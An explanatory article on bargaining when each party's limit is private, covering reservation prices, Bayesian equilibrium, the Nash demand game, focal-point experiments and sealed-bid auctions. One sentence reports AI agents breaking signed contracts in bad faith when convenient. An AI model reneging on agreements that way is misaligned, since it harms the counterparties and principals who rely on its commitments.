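# Bargaining with private resource limits: how agents that cannot see each other's constraints reach or miss agreement

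## Private limits, demands and the room for agreement

In bargaining with private limits, two parties might both gain from a deal, but each has a limit that the other cannot observe. A buyer has a highest acceptable price and a seller a lowest one. Two teams that share a pool of machines each need a minimum number to make their own project worth starting. Neither side has much reason to volunteer its limit. Economists have studied such situations since the 1960s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Computer scientists now build software that bargains under the same conditions. The main questions are how the parties find an agreement, how often they miss one that both could have accepted, and how much they lose when they do.

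### One price, two limits

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 70 for a bicycle and the seller will accept no less than 50. Each number is a limit, the worst terms a party can accept without being worse off than with no deal. Economists usually call it a reservation price or reservation value. The room for agreement is the range of prices that respect both limits, here 50 to 70. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write this range as the interval [s, b], where s is the seller's limit and b is the buyer's. If b is below s, no price is acceptable to both.

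At a price p the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Add the two and the price drops out:

(b − p) + (p − s) = b − s

The surplus is the sum of the two parties' gains from a deal compared with no deal, which here is 20. A price of 62 gives the buyer 8 and the seller 12, while a price of 51 gives them 19 and 1. So both want a deal, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one.

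Each party's gain is measured from its disagreement payoff, which is what it has if the talks fail. This payoff also sets the party's limit. The seller's 50, for example, might be a firm offer from a dealer. If the dealer raises the offer to 58, the seller's limit rises to 58 and the surplus falls to 12, though nothing about the bicycle or the buyer has changed. If the dealer offers 75, there is no room for agreement. Rowe, in the MIT teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation*, treats this last case as a negative bargaining range and adds that the parties cannot settle unless one or both change their limits.

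A party's limit is the worst price it would accept, which can differ from the price it hopes for. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wishes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if absolutely necessary. Anyone bargaining for this shopper needs to know the $1,000 limit to decide when to accept an offer and when to walk away. But a seller who knew the limit could tell how far to raise the price before losing the sale. This is the basic reason people keep their limits private even when both sides would like to trade.

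### Dividing a resource is the same problem

Suppose A and B must split 10 units of something, and no money changes hands. A needs at least m_A units to be no worse off than without a deal, and B needs at least m_B. If A gets x, then B gets 10 − x. A agrees only if x ≥ m_A, and B agrees only if 10 − x ≥ m_B, which means x ≤ 10 − m_B. A's share must therefore lie between m_A and 10 − m_B.

This has the same structure as the bicycle example. A's share corresponds to the price, m_A to the seller's cost, and 10 − m_B, the most B can give up, to the buyer's value.

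| | Agreeing on a price | Dividing 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties settle | price p | A's share x |
| Lower end of the room | seller's limit s | m_A |
| Upper end of the room | buyer's limit b | 10 − m_B |
| Surplus | b − s | 10 − m_A − m_B |
| No room when | s > b | m_A + m_B > 10 |

With m_A = 3 and m_B = 5, A can receive anything from 3 to 5 units and the surplus is 2. With m_A = 6 and m_B = 5, no deal can suit both agents, however skilled they are. Results about prices carry over to shares in this way, and vice versa.

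The translation measures surplus correctly if each limit marks the point of indifference and each further unit is worth one unit to whoever gets it. A hard constraint may not mark that point. If the bicycle is worth 90 to the buyer, who has only 70 in cash, the room still runs from 50 to 70, but a deal creates a gain of 40. Similarly, a team that cannot run its project on fewer than 3 machines is not indifferent at 3 if it would profit enormously from having them.

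A single number may also fail to describe what a party needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a game in which two AI agents buy from a common pool to complete private projects. A project might require 3 units of wood and 2 of stone and earn 50 points. Room for agreement then depends on which combinations of projects the pool can supply. Yao and colleagues measure it by dividing the highest reward the pair can earn jointly by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. A ratio of 1 means that both agents can carry out their best plans at once, and a ratio of 0.5 means that their plans conflict badly.

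When two parties each name a share of a fixed total, part of it may go to nobody. This doesn't happen in a sale, where the buyer of a bicycle keeps whatever money he does not pay. The word "unshared" is therefore ambiguous, since it can describe a limit that only its owner knows or part of a resource that nobody has claimed. Suppose A, who needs 3 of the 10 units and has told no one, asks for 4, and B asks for 5. A's limit of 3 is unshared in the first sense, and the one unclaimed unit is unshared in the second.

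Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2024), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, use the second sense when they describe learning agents that negotiate by "minimising unshared resources". Their agents play a demand game, in which two players simultaneously name shares of a known total and get them only if the shares add up to no more than that total. The agents try to keep the unclaimed amount small. They do not run down a private stock or disclose anything. Below, "private limit" always refers to the first sense and "unclaimed amount" to the second.

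### Types and Bayesian equilibrium

If the buyer and the seller of the bicycle knew each other's limits, they would only have to agree on a price between 50 and 70. When the limits are private, each must guess the other's. The buyer's best offer depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's limit. It also depends on what the seller believes about the buyer's limit, since a seller who expects a high limit will hold out for more, and on what the seller thinks the buyer believes, and so on without end.

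Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress on games with incomplete information, in which players lack full knowledge of one another's payoffs, options or beliefs. One of his examples is two firms competing on price, where neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. He avoided the regress by adding a lottery that assigns each player a type before play starts. A type consists of everything the player knows privately, including their own limit and whatever they have learned about the opponent. Each player sees only their own type, but both know the probability of every pair of types, so the ordinary methods of game theory apply.

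Harsanyi offers a second reading that does not require the lottery to take place. In it, chance draws the two players from large populations of mixed types, much as a shopkeeper thinks of the next customer. He also shows that hidden resources need no separate theory, because an option that a player lacks the means to use is equivalent to an available one that always brings a terrible payoff. Bergemann and colleagues do the same when they assign a payoff of minus infinity to any price beyond a party's limit.

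The assumption that both players know the odds and agree on them is demanding. Two strangers haggling over a bicycle may disagree about what bicycles sell for, and Harsanyi treats such inconsistent beliefs as a separate case. Experimenters can create shared beliefs by telling the players the odds. In the bargaining tests of Erdogan and colleagues, each agent learns its own figure and is told that the buyer's value and the seller's cost both come from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. Theorists often also assume that the two draws are independent, so that a player's own limit carries no information about the other's. This assumption fails whenever a common market price pushes both limits up or down together.

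A strategy in such a game is a plan for every type, such as what a player would do with a limit of 70 or with a limit of 100. Two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every type, each is best against the other given what a player of that type believes about the opponent. Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that these equilibria correspond exactly to the ordinary equilibria of the game with the lottery added.

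A small case shows how it works. The seller's limit is 20 or 50 and the buyer's is 70 or 100, all with equal chances and independently. The buyer makes one offer, and the seller takes it or leaves it. The seller's best plan is to accept anything at or above the limit, so the buyer has only two offers worth considering:

- An offer of 50 always succeeds. It earns 20 for a buyer with limit 70 and 50 for a buyer with limit 100.
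- An offer of 20 succeeds half the time. It earns 25 on average for the buyer with limit 70 (half of 50) and 40 for the buyer with limit 100 (half of 80).

In equilibrium, the buyer with limit 100 therefore offers 50, and the buyer with limit 70 offers 20. All four possible pairings have room for agreement, but the buyer with limit 70 and the seller with limit 50 make no deal and lose a surplus of 20. Neither made a mistake, because the buyer's low offer was a reasonable gamble given the odds.

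Chatterjee (1985) argues in *Disagreement in bargaining* that models with incomplete information are attractive because disagreement follows almost naturally from rational play, whereas models in which everyone knows everything have difficulty explaining it. A better rule than the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the example would rescue some deals, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that in general no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

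### Four ways a bargain can end

Whether a bargain went well depends on how it ended and on whether there was room in the first place. There are four cases:

- a deal within both limits, such as the bicycle at 62;
- no deal where there was no room, which is the right result;
- a missed agreement, where the parties part without a deal although there was room for one;
- a loss-making deal, which breaks the limit of at least one party.

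A party may accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal, whether or not there is room for agreement. If the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's is 50, selling the bicycle for 75 leaves the buyer 5 worse off than no deal and the seller 25 better off, so the two still gain 20 in total. But if the buyer's limit is 50 and the seller's is 70, any price leaves the two 20 worse off in total. At 60, for example, each loses 10. Limits can also change during the talks. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate on a person's behalf, the person tightens the limit partway through in 30 percent of situations, and an agreement that satisfies only the old limit counts as a breach.

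The share of bargains ending in a deal is a poor measure of success. About 35 percent of the bargains that Bergemann and colleagues' sampling procedure generates have no room for agreement, so any deal in them harms someone. In Liu's test, a simple program that accepted the first offer broke its principal's limit in 99 percent of scenarios. It is also easy to mistake a missed agreement for a justified refusal, because only someone who knows both limits can tell them apart. Laboratory experimenters know the limits because they assign them, but anyone studying a real market has to infer them.

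Missed agreements have four main causes. The parties' demands may add up to more than there is to divide. The parties may shade their bids, each bidding as if its limit were tighter than it is, until the bids no longer meet. They may delay, each holding out to convince the other that its limit is firm, while the surplus shrinks or the opportunity passes. Or they may reach an agreement and then fail to carry it out.

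An agreement can also fail after it is reached, which is easy to overlook because most records end when the parties agree. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents negotiate trade between simulated countries, distinguishes negotiations that end in consensus without producing a valid term on tariffs or shares from those that produce valid terms but too little trade, for instance because capacity runs short. Yao and colleagues found agents that lost track of their commitments between messages. Agents may also act in bad faith. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents broke signed contracts when it was convenient. Explicit prohibitions made this less common but often substantially reduced the contracts' value.

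## How demands clash when both sides know the total

Bargaining can fail even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose A and B play a demand game for 10 units, and both know that each gets nothing without a deal. If their demands add up to more than 10, the demands clash and both players get nothing.

The demand game comes from the mathematician John Nash. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the outcome of a negotiation once from general properties that a solution ought to have and once from a model of the negotiation itself, which includes the demand game.

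### Every full division is an equilibrium

If B demands 4, A does best to demand 6, since 7 would clash and 5 would waste a unit. If A demands 6, B does best to demand 4, so the pair is an equilibrium. Every other pair that adds up to 10, such as 9 and 1 or 5 and 5, is also an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both players demand all 10, because a player who faces a demand of 10 gets nothing whatever they do.

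The players have a coordination problem. Each would like 9 but would rather have 1 than nothing, and each player's best demand depends on the other's, which they can't see. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) note in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that Nash's case for expecting rational players to reach an equilibrium assumes a unique rational prediction, which each player can work out. The demand game has no such prediction. If A expects the division 6 and 4 while B expects 4 and 6, each demands 6. Each demand is part of an equilibrium, but together they exceed the total, so both players get nothing.

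### How much is lost when the players mix

Suppose each player demands either x or 10 − x, where x is below 5, and picks between them at random. The low demand always succeeds and earns x. The high demand succeeds only if the other player's demand is low. If that happens with probability p, the high demand earns p(10 − x) on average. A player will mix only if both options earn the same, so

x = p(10 − x), which gives p = x/(10 − x).

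No other demand does better. A demand between x and 10 − x clashes with the high demand just as 10 − x does, but earns less when it succeeds. A demand above 10 − x always clashes.

With x = 4, each player demands 4 two thirds of the time and 6 one third of the time. Both demand 6 in 1 round of 9, which destroys all 10 units. Both demand 4 in 4 rounds of 9, which leaves 2 units unclaimed. In the other 4 rounds of 9, the demands add up to exactly 10. On average per round, the players lose 1.1 units to clashes and 0.9 to unclaimed amounts, and they earn 8 of the 10 between them.

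When x = 2, each player makes the low demand with a probability of only 1/4. On average, they clash in 9 of every 16 rounds and earn a combined 4 per round. The table gives more cases.

| Demands | Chance of the low demand | Chance of a clash | Average lost to clashes | Average left unclaimed | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or 5.5 | 82% | 3% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 4 or 6 | 67% | 11% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8 |
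| 3 or 7 | 43% | 33% | 3.3 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 2 or 8 | 25% | 56% | 5.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 or 9 | 11% | 79% | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

Each player earns exactly x on average, the same amount the low demand guarantees, because losses from clashes fully offset the gains from demanding more. When the two demands are close to 5, most of the loss comes from units that nobody claimed, but when they are further apart, nearly all of it comes from clashes.

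The two demands have to add up to the total. Connell and Rasmusen explain why in *Splitting a Pie*. If the players chose between 3 and 6, for example, a player about to demand 3 could demand 4 at no greater risk. They also work out an equilibrium in which the players use every demand in a range. For a range of 4 to 6, each player demands exactly 4 with probability 2/3 and otherwise demands more. Each still earns 4 on average. Clashes occur in only about 7 percent of rounds, but the players leave more unclaimed, and the total loss is again 2.

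Connell and Rasmusen find it strange that a successful bargain should leave part of the total unclaimed. They prefer a rule that divides the whole total in proportion to compatible demands, so that two demands of 4 from a total of 10 bring 5 each. This makes the low demand more attractive. When players can demand either 4 or 6, the probability of demanding 4 rises from 67 to 80 percent, clashes fall from 1 round in 9 to 1 in 25, and joint earnings rise from 8 to 9.6. The rule for the remainder therefore affects how often players clash, as well as how much they waste when their demands are compatible.

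The calculation does not require negotiators to choose their demands at random, and few do. Kuhn and colleagues explain that one player's mixture can represent the other player's uncertainty about what that player will do. It can also describe a population where two thirds of the members always demand 4, one third always demand 6, and strangers meet at random.

### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash tried to single out one equilibrium by making the players slightly unsure which demands are feasible. Demands that add up to 10 or less always succeed, and above 10 the chance of success falls smoothly towards 0. Each player now has to weigh a slightly larger share against a slightly larger risk of getting nothing.

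Suppose player A demands about 7 units and player B about 3. A small increase in either demand lowers the chance of agreement by the same amount, but A has about 7 units to lose and B only about 3. At some level of risk, A would therefore prefer to lower its demand while B would still prefer to raise its own. The players want to stop at the same point only if they have equal amounts to lose.

For example, suppose the chance of success is 1 − e², where e is the amount by which the total demand exceeds 10, and the chance is 0 once e reaches 1. A player demanding about 7 gains nothing by demanding more once e reaches roughly 0.07, while a player demanding about 3 reaches that point at roughly 0.16. In the only equilibrium where anyone earns anything, both players demand about 5.05 and have a 99 percent chance of success. If the zone of doubt shrinks from one unit to a tenth of a unit, each player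 demands 5.0005.

If demands a and b succeed with probability h(a, b), A's expected payoff is a × h and B's is b × h. The pair of demands that maximizes a × b × h is an equilibrium of the blurred game. With b held fixed, that pair also maximizes a × h, so A cannot do better by changing its demand, and the same is true for B. As the blur shrinks, the pair approaches the feasible division with the largest product a × b, which is 5 and 5 for a fixed total of 10.

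If the players would get something without a deal, they maximise the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs d_A and d_B, which is (a − d_A)(b − d_B). With a total of 10, d_A = 4 and d_B = 2, the surplus is 4, so each player gains 2, and A gets 6 and B gets 4. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Nash also derived it from axioms, including that the parties waste nothing, that a symmetric problem has a symmetric solution, and that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged.

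Besides a little doubt about the total, the argument depends on, among other things, how the chance of success falls as the sum of the demands rises. If it fell in a straight line from 1 at a sum of 10 to 0 at a sum of 11, a player demanding 3 would have no reason to push the sum past 10, since asking for 0.01 more would lower the expected value of the original 3 units by about 0.03. Every division of the full 10 units that gave each player at least 1 would remain an equilibrium. Such divisions survive some of the forms of doubt that Nash allowed, but only the Nash division survives all of them.

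The blur must also affect both players alike. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) argue that Nash's construction has symmetry built in. They define similar blurs in which the same excess cuts one player's expected payoff more steeply than the other's, and prove that these select unequal divisions. For a total of 10, one such blur selects 7 and 3, and another selects 2 and 8. They also quote an early objection by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant".

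A different rule for clashes can also change the answer. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, studied a game in which incompatible demands sometimes lead to a second stage, where one of the two demands is picked at random and carried out. The most robust equilibrium then gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. This matches Nash's solution when two players divide a fixed sum of money and care only about their own amount. The two solutions can differ when a unit one player gives up is worth more or less than a unit to the other.

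Smoothing gives a good reason to expect players to divide the surplus equally when they are in similar positions and judge the risk of a clash the same way, but it cannot show that an equal division is right for players who judge that risk differently.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, put the smoothed game to a laboratory test. Groups of 12 students played a demand game for lottery tickets, each ticket adding one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. The possible divisions lay along a bent line, so that four well-known principles recommended different outcomes:

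- equal gains, at 4.1 tickets each;
- the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at 6.8 and 3.4;
- the Nash solution, at 8.4 and 2.9;
- the largest total, at 9.9 and 2.1.

Demands slightly beyond the line could still succeed, with a probability that fell smoothly with distance from it. The students first played ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands gradually moved towards one of the four outcomes. They then played 40 games against one another, changing partners and roles.

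After the practice games, groups began the real games near whichever outcome they had seen. Groups that started at equal gains or at the largest total then moved away, and their median demands ended about 2.6 and 1.5 tickets, respectively, from where the experimenters had tried to place them. Groups that started at the Nash solution stayed within about 0.1 tickets of it. This supports the idea that experienced players respond to small risks of a clash, but it doesn't single out Nash's solution. The computer accepted demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, so the game had 12 exact equilibria, from demands of 6.3 and 3.6 to demands of 9.3 and 2.5, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Where a group ended within that range could still depend on where it began.

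Afterwards the students said what division they thought would be fair. The median answer in each group closely followed what the group had ended up doing.

### Focal points and the pull of the equal split

Strangers who meet once have no shared history to guide them. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that they look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both and each expects the other to expect. In one of his examples, two armies stop their advance at a river because both commanders see it as the obvious place to stop. The river may leave one side with less land, but a commander who expects the other to stop there can do no better than accept it.

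The obvious way to divide a sum of money between two people is half each. The survey *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a version of the demand game in which two players received four playing cards each and could win £10 by pooling four aces. The rules for dividing the money did not depend on who held the aces. When each player held two aces, 95 percent of players demanded £5. When one player held one ace and the other held three, about half of each group still demanded £5, but 33 percent of those with one ace asked for only £2.50. Of those with three aces, 24 percent asked for £6 and 12 percent for £7.50.

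When there is a second plausible answer, two players can together demand too much or too little. Based on these figures, if players with one ace and players with three met at random, one would demand £5 and the other £6 or £7.50 in about 17 percent of pairs, which is more than the total. In another 17 percent, one would demand £2.50 and the other £5, leaving £2.50 unclaimed.

Free discussion does not always settle which principle applies. Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs bargain for a fixed time over 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. If the prizes were $20 and $5, an equal split of the points would give the first player an expected $10 and the second $2.50. Splitting the points 20 to 80 would equalize their expected earnings. Isoni and colleagues report that agreements clustered at 50 points each when players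 knew only their own prize, and often moved towards equal expected earnings when they knew both.

In Roth's bargaining experiments, every player knew that there were 100 points to divide and that failing to agree would earn them nothing. *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that 10 to 20 percent of trials ended without a deal, although theory predicts no disagreement under these conditions. The paper attributes these failures to players differing over which focal point was acceptable.

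An equal split may be popular because people like equality rather than because it helps them coordinate. Experimenters have therefore used cues that nobody has a reason to care about. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When a match paid both of them $5, 76 percent chose X, so two randomly paired players would match 64 percent of the time. When each letter favoured a different player, paying that player $5.10 and the other $5, the matching rate fell to 38 percent.

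Other cues work better. In another experiment, players claimed discs on a grid, and a pair earned nothing if both claimed the same disc. The layout helped when the discs were worth similar amounts, because following it cost neither player much. With discs worth 6 and 5, pairs collected 65 percent of the available money when each disc lay near one player's base, compared with 49 percent when the layout gave no hint. With discs worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37 and 35 percent, a difference that was no longer significant.

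A later version of the disc game tested whether people follow such cues more readily when they do not know which of them the cue favours. Players knew either only their own values or no individual values at all. Those who knew only their own values claimed the nearer disc less often than players in comparable games with full information.

### Simultaneous demands against free-form bargaining

The demand game is harsh because each side makes a single blind demand, while real bargainers can usually make another offer. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, compared the demand game with bargaining that allows repeated offers. Pairs of students at the University of Aberdeen divided £10. Half the students played the demand game. The others had two minutes in which either player could propose any division and accept any of the other's proposals,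 but could send no other messages.

The students earned unequal disagreement payoffs. Before each bargain, they spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each string they completed correctly earned them 15 pence if the bargain failed. One student in a pair usually had longer strings. The disagreement payoff averaged about £4.30 for the better-placed student and about £2.60 for the other. Both students saw both amounts before bargaining. The two amounts together came to less than £10 in all 440 pairs, so every failure was a missed agreement.

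Pairs reached agreement in 61.8 percent of demand games and in 80.0 percent of free-form bargains. Compatible demands averaged £5.07 and £4.40, leaving about 53 pence of the £10 unclaimed, whereas free-form agreements used almost all of it. If failed bargains had the average surplus of about £3.10, clashes cost a pair roughly £1.20 per demand game on average, and unclaimed money cost another 33 pence. Together these losses are about half of what the pair stood to gain, compared with about a fifth in free-form bargaining, where almost all of the loss came from failures to agree.

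Equal splits were common in both procedures when both students could accept them. When neither student had a fallback worth more than £5, 54 percent of agreements in the demand game and 42 percent in free-form bargaining were exactly £5 each. In about a quarter of pairs, one student had earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have been worse off with an equal split than with no deal. In those pairs, equal splits made up only 5 percent of agreements in the demand game and 8 percent in free-form bargaining.

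The pull towards £5 also blunted the advantage of a good alternative. In the Nash solution, an extra £1 of disagreement payoff raises a player's own share by 50 pence, and an extra £1 for the opponent lowers it by 50 pence. Anbarci and Feltovich add the two effects together, so that full use of one's position scores 1. Agreements gave the following scores:

| | Demand game | Free-form bargaining |
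|---|---|---|
| Neither disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One disagreement payoff above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the last figure, 0.87, is statistically compatible with full use. The likely reason is that a player making one blind demand has to guess what the other will ask for, and £5 is the easiest guess. With time for offers and replies, students could look for something closer to an equal division of the surplus without risking the whole agreement on a single demand. Once £5 was unacceptable to one of them, both had to consider other divisions.

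Free-form bargaining still failed in one case out of five, even though both bargainers knew the total and both limits. The short deadline may have contributed. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, an experiment published in 2019, found more disagreements and fewer equal splits when bargainers had less time. But in Anbarci and Feltovich's free-form game, two thirds of the students who failed to agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds, so most of them do not seem to have run out of time in the middle of an exchange.

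## How hiding a limit loses deals in a single round of bids

The students in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment could see what each of them would get without a deal. Most buyers and sellers lack this information, so each can try to get a better price by pretending its limit is tighter than it is. This is easiest to see in a single round of sealed bids, which Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The buyer and the seller each name a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two bids. Otherwise they don't trade, and there is no second round.

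This is close to the demand game, because bids that don't meet leave both sides with nothing, just as clashing demands do. It differs in that neither side knows how much there is to divide, if anything. Also, when the bids overlap, the halfway price splits the overlap equally, so nothing goes unclaimed.

### Why both sides shade

The buyer has a limit v, for value, and bids b, while the seller has a limit c, for cost, and bids s. If they trade, the price is halfway between the bids. Suppose the buyer's limit is 70. Bidding 70 would secure every deal worth having, but the buyer would gain nothing from a deal with a seller who asks 70. A buyer who bids 69 instead loses only the deals with sellers who ask between 69 and 70, each worth at most 0.50, and pays 0.50 less in every other deal. A small enough cut therefore always raises the buyer's expected gain, provided the buyer has some chance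 of a deal.

Each further cut of 1 saves another 0.50 on the deals that remain, but fewer remain, and each deal lost would have been worth more. The best bid balances the two effects:

(v − b) × f(b) = ½ × F(b)

F(b) is the chance that the seller asks b or less, and f(b) is the rate at which this chance rises with b. The left side is the loss from lowering the bid slightly, and the right side is the saving. The seller faces the same trade-off when raising the ask, and so asks for more than c.

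Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that bidders shade more when they are more likely to reach a deal. A buyer with a very high limit will probably trade even if it bids lower, so shading saves it money in many deals and puts few at risk. A buyer with a low limit has little to save because it is less likely to trade at all.

If both sides bid their true limits, they would make every worthwhile deal, but neither would keep doing so because each could gain by shading its bid. Suppose both limits are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and sellers always ask exactly their limit. A buyer with a limit of 70 gains 12.25 on average by bidding 70, but 16.33 by bidding 46.67. Sellers can profit from honest buyers in the same way. If both sides shade by the amount that would be best against an honest opponent, they trade only when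 the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 50, and they lose half of the total gains that honest bidding would produce. In equilibrium, each side allows for the other's shading, and both shade somewhat less than this.

### Limits spread evenly between 0 and 1

The standard example rescales the limits to run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and the two limits independent. Suppose the seller asks

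s = 2c/3 + 1/4.

These asks run evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. For a bid b in that range, f(b) is 3/2 and F(b) is 3/2 × (b − 1/4). The buyer's condition becomes v − b = ½(b − 1/4), which gives

b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for a seller facing these bids gives 2c/3 + 1/4 again. Each strategy is best against the other, so the pair is a Bayesian equilibrium. Economists call it the linear equilibrium because each side's bid rises in a straight line with its own limit.

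The formulas give odd bids at the ends of the range, such as a bid of 1/12 from a buyer whose limit is 0. That bid exceeds the buyer's limit but never leads to a trade, because no seller asks less than 1/4. Buyers with limits below 1/4 and sellers with limits above 3/4 never trade, and any other bids that kept them from trading would work equally well.

The two parties trade if the buyer's bid, 2v/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's ask, 2c/3 + 1/4, so v must exceed c by at least 1/4. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bicycle's buyer, with a limit of 70, would bid 55, and the seller, with a limit of 50, would ask 58.33. They would miss a deal worth 20. If the seller's limit were 40, the seller would ask 51.67 and they would trade at 53.33.

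The buyer's limit exceeds the seller's half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3, so the expected surplus would be 1/6 if every mutually beneficial trade happened (the first best). In the linear equilibrium, the parties trade in 9 of every 32 pairings, with an average gap of 1/2. Their expected surplus is therefore 9/64, about 84 percent of the first best. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can do better in this example without outside money.

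The parties miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals but still capture 84 percent of the surplus, because the missed deals are the small ones, with an average gap of only 0.12. A count of missed agreements can therefore make a procedure look much worse than a measure of lost surplus does.

### A fixed price and a single offer

Two simpler procedures provide a comparison for the sealed bids. In one, an outsider fixes the price at 1/2 and each party says yes or no. Neither has any reason to lie, since the answers cannot change the price. They trade only if v is at least 1/2 and c is at most 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. When they trade, v exceeds c by 1/2 on average, so the expected surplus is 1/8.

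In the other, the buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts an offer of p if c is no higher than p, which happens with probability p. The buyer's expected gain is therefore (v − p) × p, which is highest at p = v/2, so the buyer offers v/2. The seller accepts this offer if v is at least twice c, and the expected surplus is again 1/8. If the seller makes the offer instead, the results are the same with the roles reversed.

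| Procedure | They trade if | Worthwhile deals missed | Expected surplus | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | v ≥ c | none | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed bids, linear equilibrium | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 7 in 16 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 1 in 2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Buyer's single offer | v ≥ 2c | 1 in 2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The fixed price misses only slightly more deals than the sealed bids do, but the deals it misses are worth more. At a price of 1/2, a buyer with a limit of 0.95 and a seller with a limit of 0.55 cannot trade, even though a deal would create a surplus of 0.40. A buyer with a limit of 0.51 and a seller with a limit of 0.49 can trade, but their surplus is only 0.02. Sealed bids let the price move with the limits, so the deals with the largest surplus still go through.

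The party making a single offer may still prefer that procedure to sealed bids. When the buyer makes the offer, the buyer gains 1/12, or 0.083, on average and the seller gains half that. With sealed bids, each gains about 0.070. A buyer who could choose the procedure would therefore choose to make a single offer, even though the combined gain is smaller.

Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a family of rules that includes both cases. The price is kb + (1 − k)s, where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 1/2, the price is halfway between the bids. At k = 1, the price is the buyer's bid, so the seller gains nothing by asking for more than c, and the buyer is in effect making a single offer.

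### The parties have to walk away

In the linear equilibrium, a bid reveals the bidder's limit. For example, anyone who knows the buyer's strategy can work out from a bid of 55 that the buyer's limit is 70. If the parties see each other's bids after failing to trade, they may therefore discover that they missed a worthwhile deal. Ausubel and colleagues note that this happens in 7 of every 32 pairings, and that the rules then require both parties to leave.

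In practice, a buyer and seller who failed to agree would be tempted to bid again. If they expect a second chance, the buyer risks less by starting low and the seller risks less by starting high, so the bids in the linear equilibrium are no longer best. The 84 percent figure therefore depends on both sides committing to stop after one round, which two people haggling over a bicycle would find hard to do.

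Some traders also have a reason to reject the procedure before it starts. A buyer with a limit below 1/4 knows that no deal will follow, as does a seller with a limit above 3/4. Such a trader would lose nothing by proposing another way to trade, and 7 of every 16 pairings include at least one.

### Too many equilibria

The linear equilibrium is only one of many. In the simplest alternative, both sides expect a particular price, say 1/2. Buyers with limits of at least 1/2 bid exactly 1/2 and the rest bid 0. Sellers with limits up to 1/2 ask exactly 1/2 and the rest ask 1. A buyer who bids a little more than 1/2 pays more without gaining any deals, and one who bids a little less loses every deal. The same reasoning applies to sellers, so nobody gains by changing. The outcome is the same as if someone had imposed a fixed price of 1/2.

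Any other price p between 0 and 1 also works. The expected surplus is p(1 − p)/2, which is 75 percent of the first best at p = 0.5 but only 27 percent at p = 0.9.

Bids can also have more than one step. In one equilibrium with prices of 1/3 and 2/3, buyers bid 1/3 if their limit is between 1/3 and about 0.76, and 2/3 if it is higher. Sellers ask 1/3 if their limit is below about 0.24, and 2/3 if it is between about 0.24 and 2/3. No one else trades. This equilibrium achieves 79 percent of the first-best gains from trade, because the parties with the most to gain can offer a price less favourable to themselves and trade with more partners.

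In another equilibrium, no one trades. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, a buyer could get a deal only by bidding 1, which is at least as much as the bicycle is worth to any buyer. A seller could get a deal only by asking 0. Neither can gain by changing alone, even if the buyer would pay up to 0.9 and the seller would accept as little as 0.1.

*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (Leininger, Linhart and Radner, 1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for the uniform example, one with smooth strategies and one with steps. The surplus in these equilibria ranges from the best attainable down to zero. Satterthwaite and Williams also proved that many equilibria exist for a broad class of beliefs about the other party's limit. The ones they studied generally fall short of the best any voluntary procedure could achieve, so the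 linear equilibrium's success in the uniform example is unusual.

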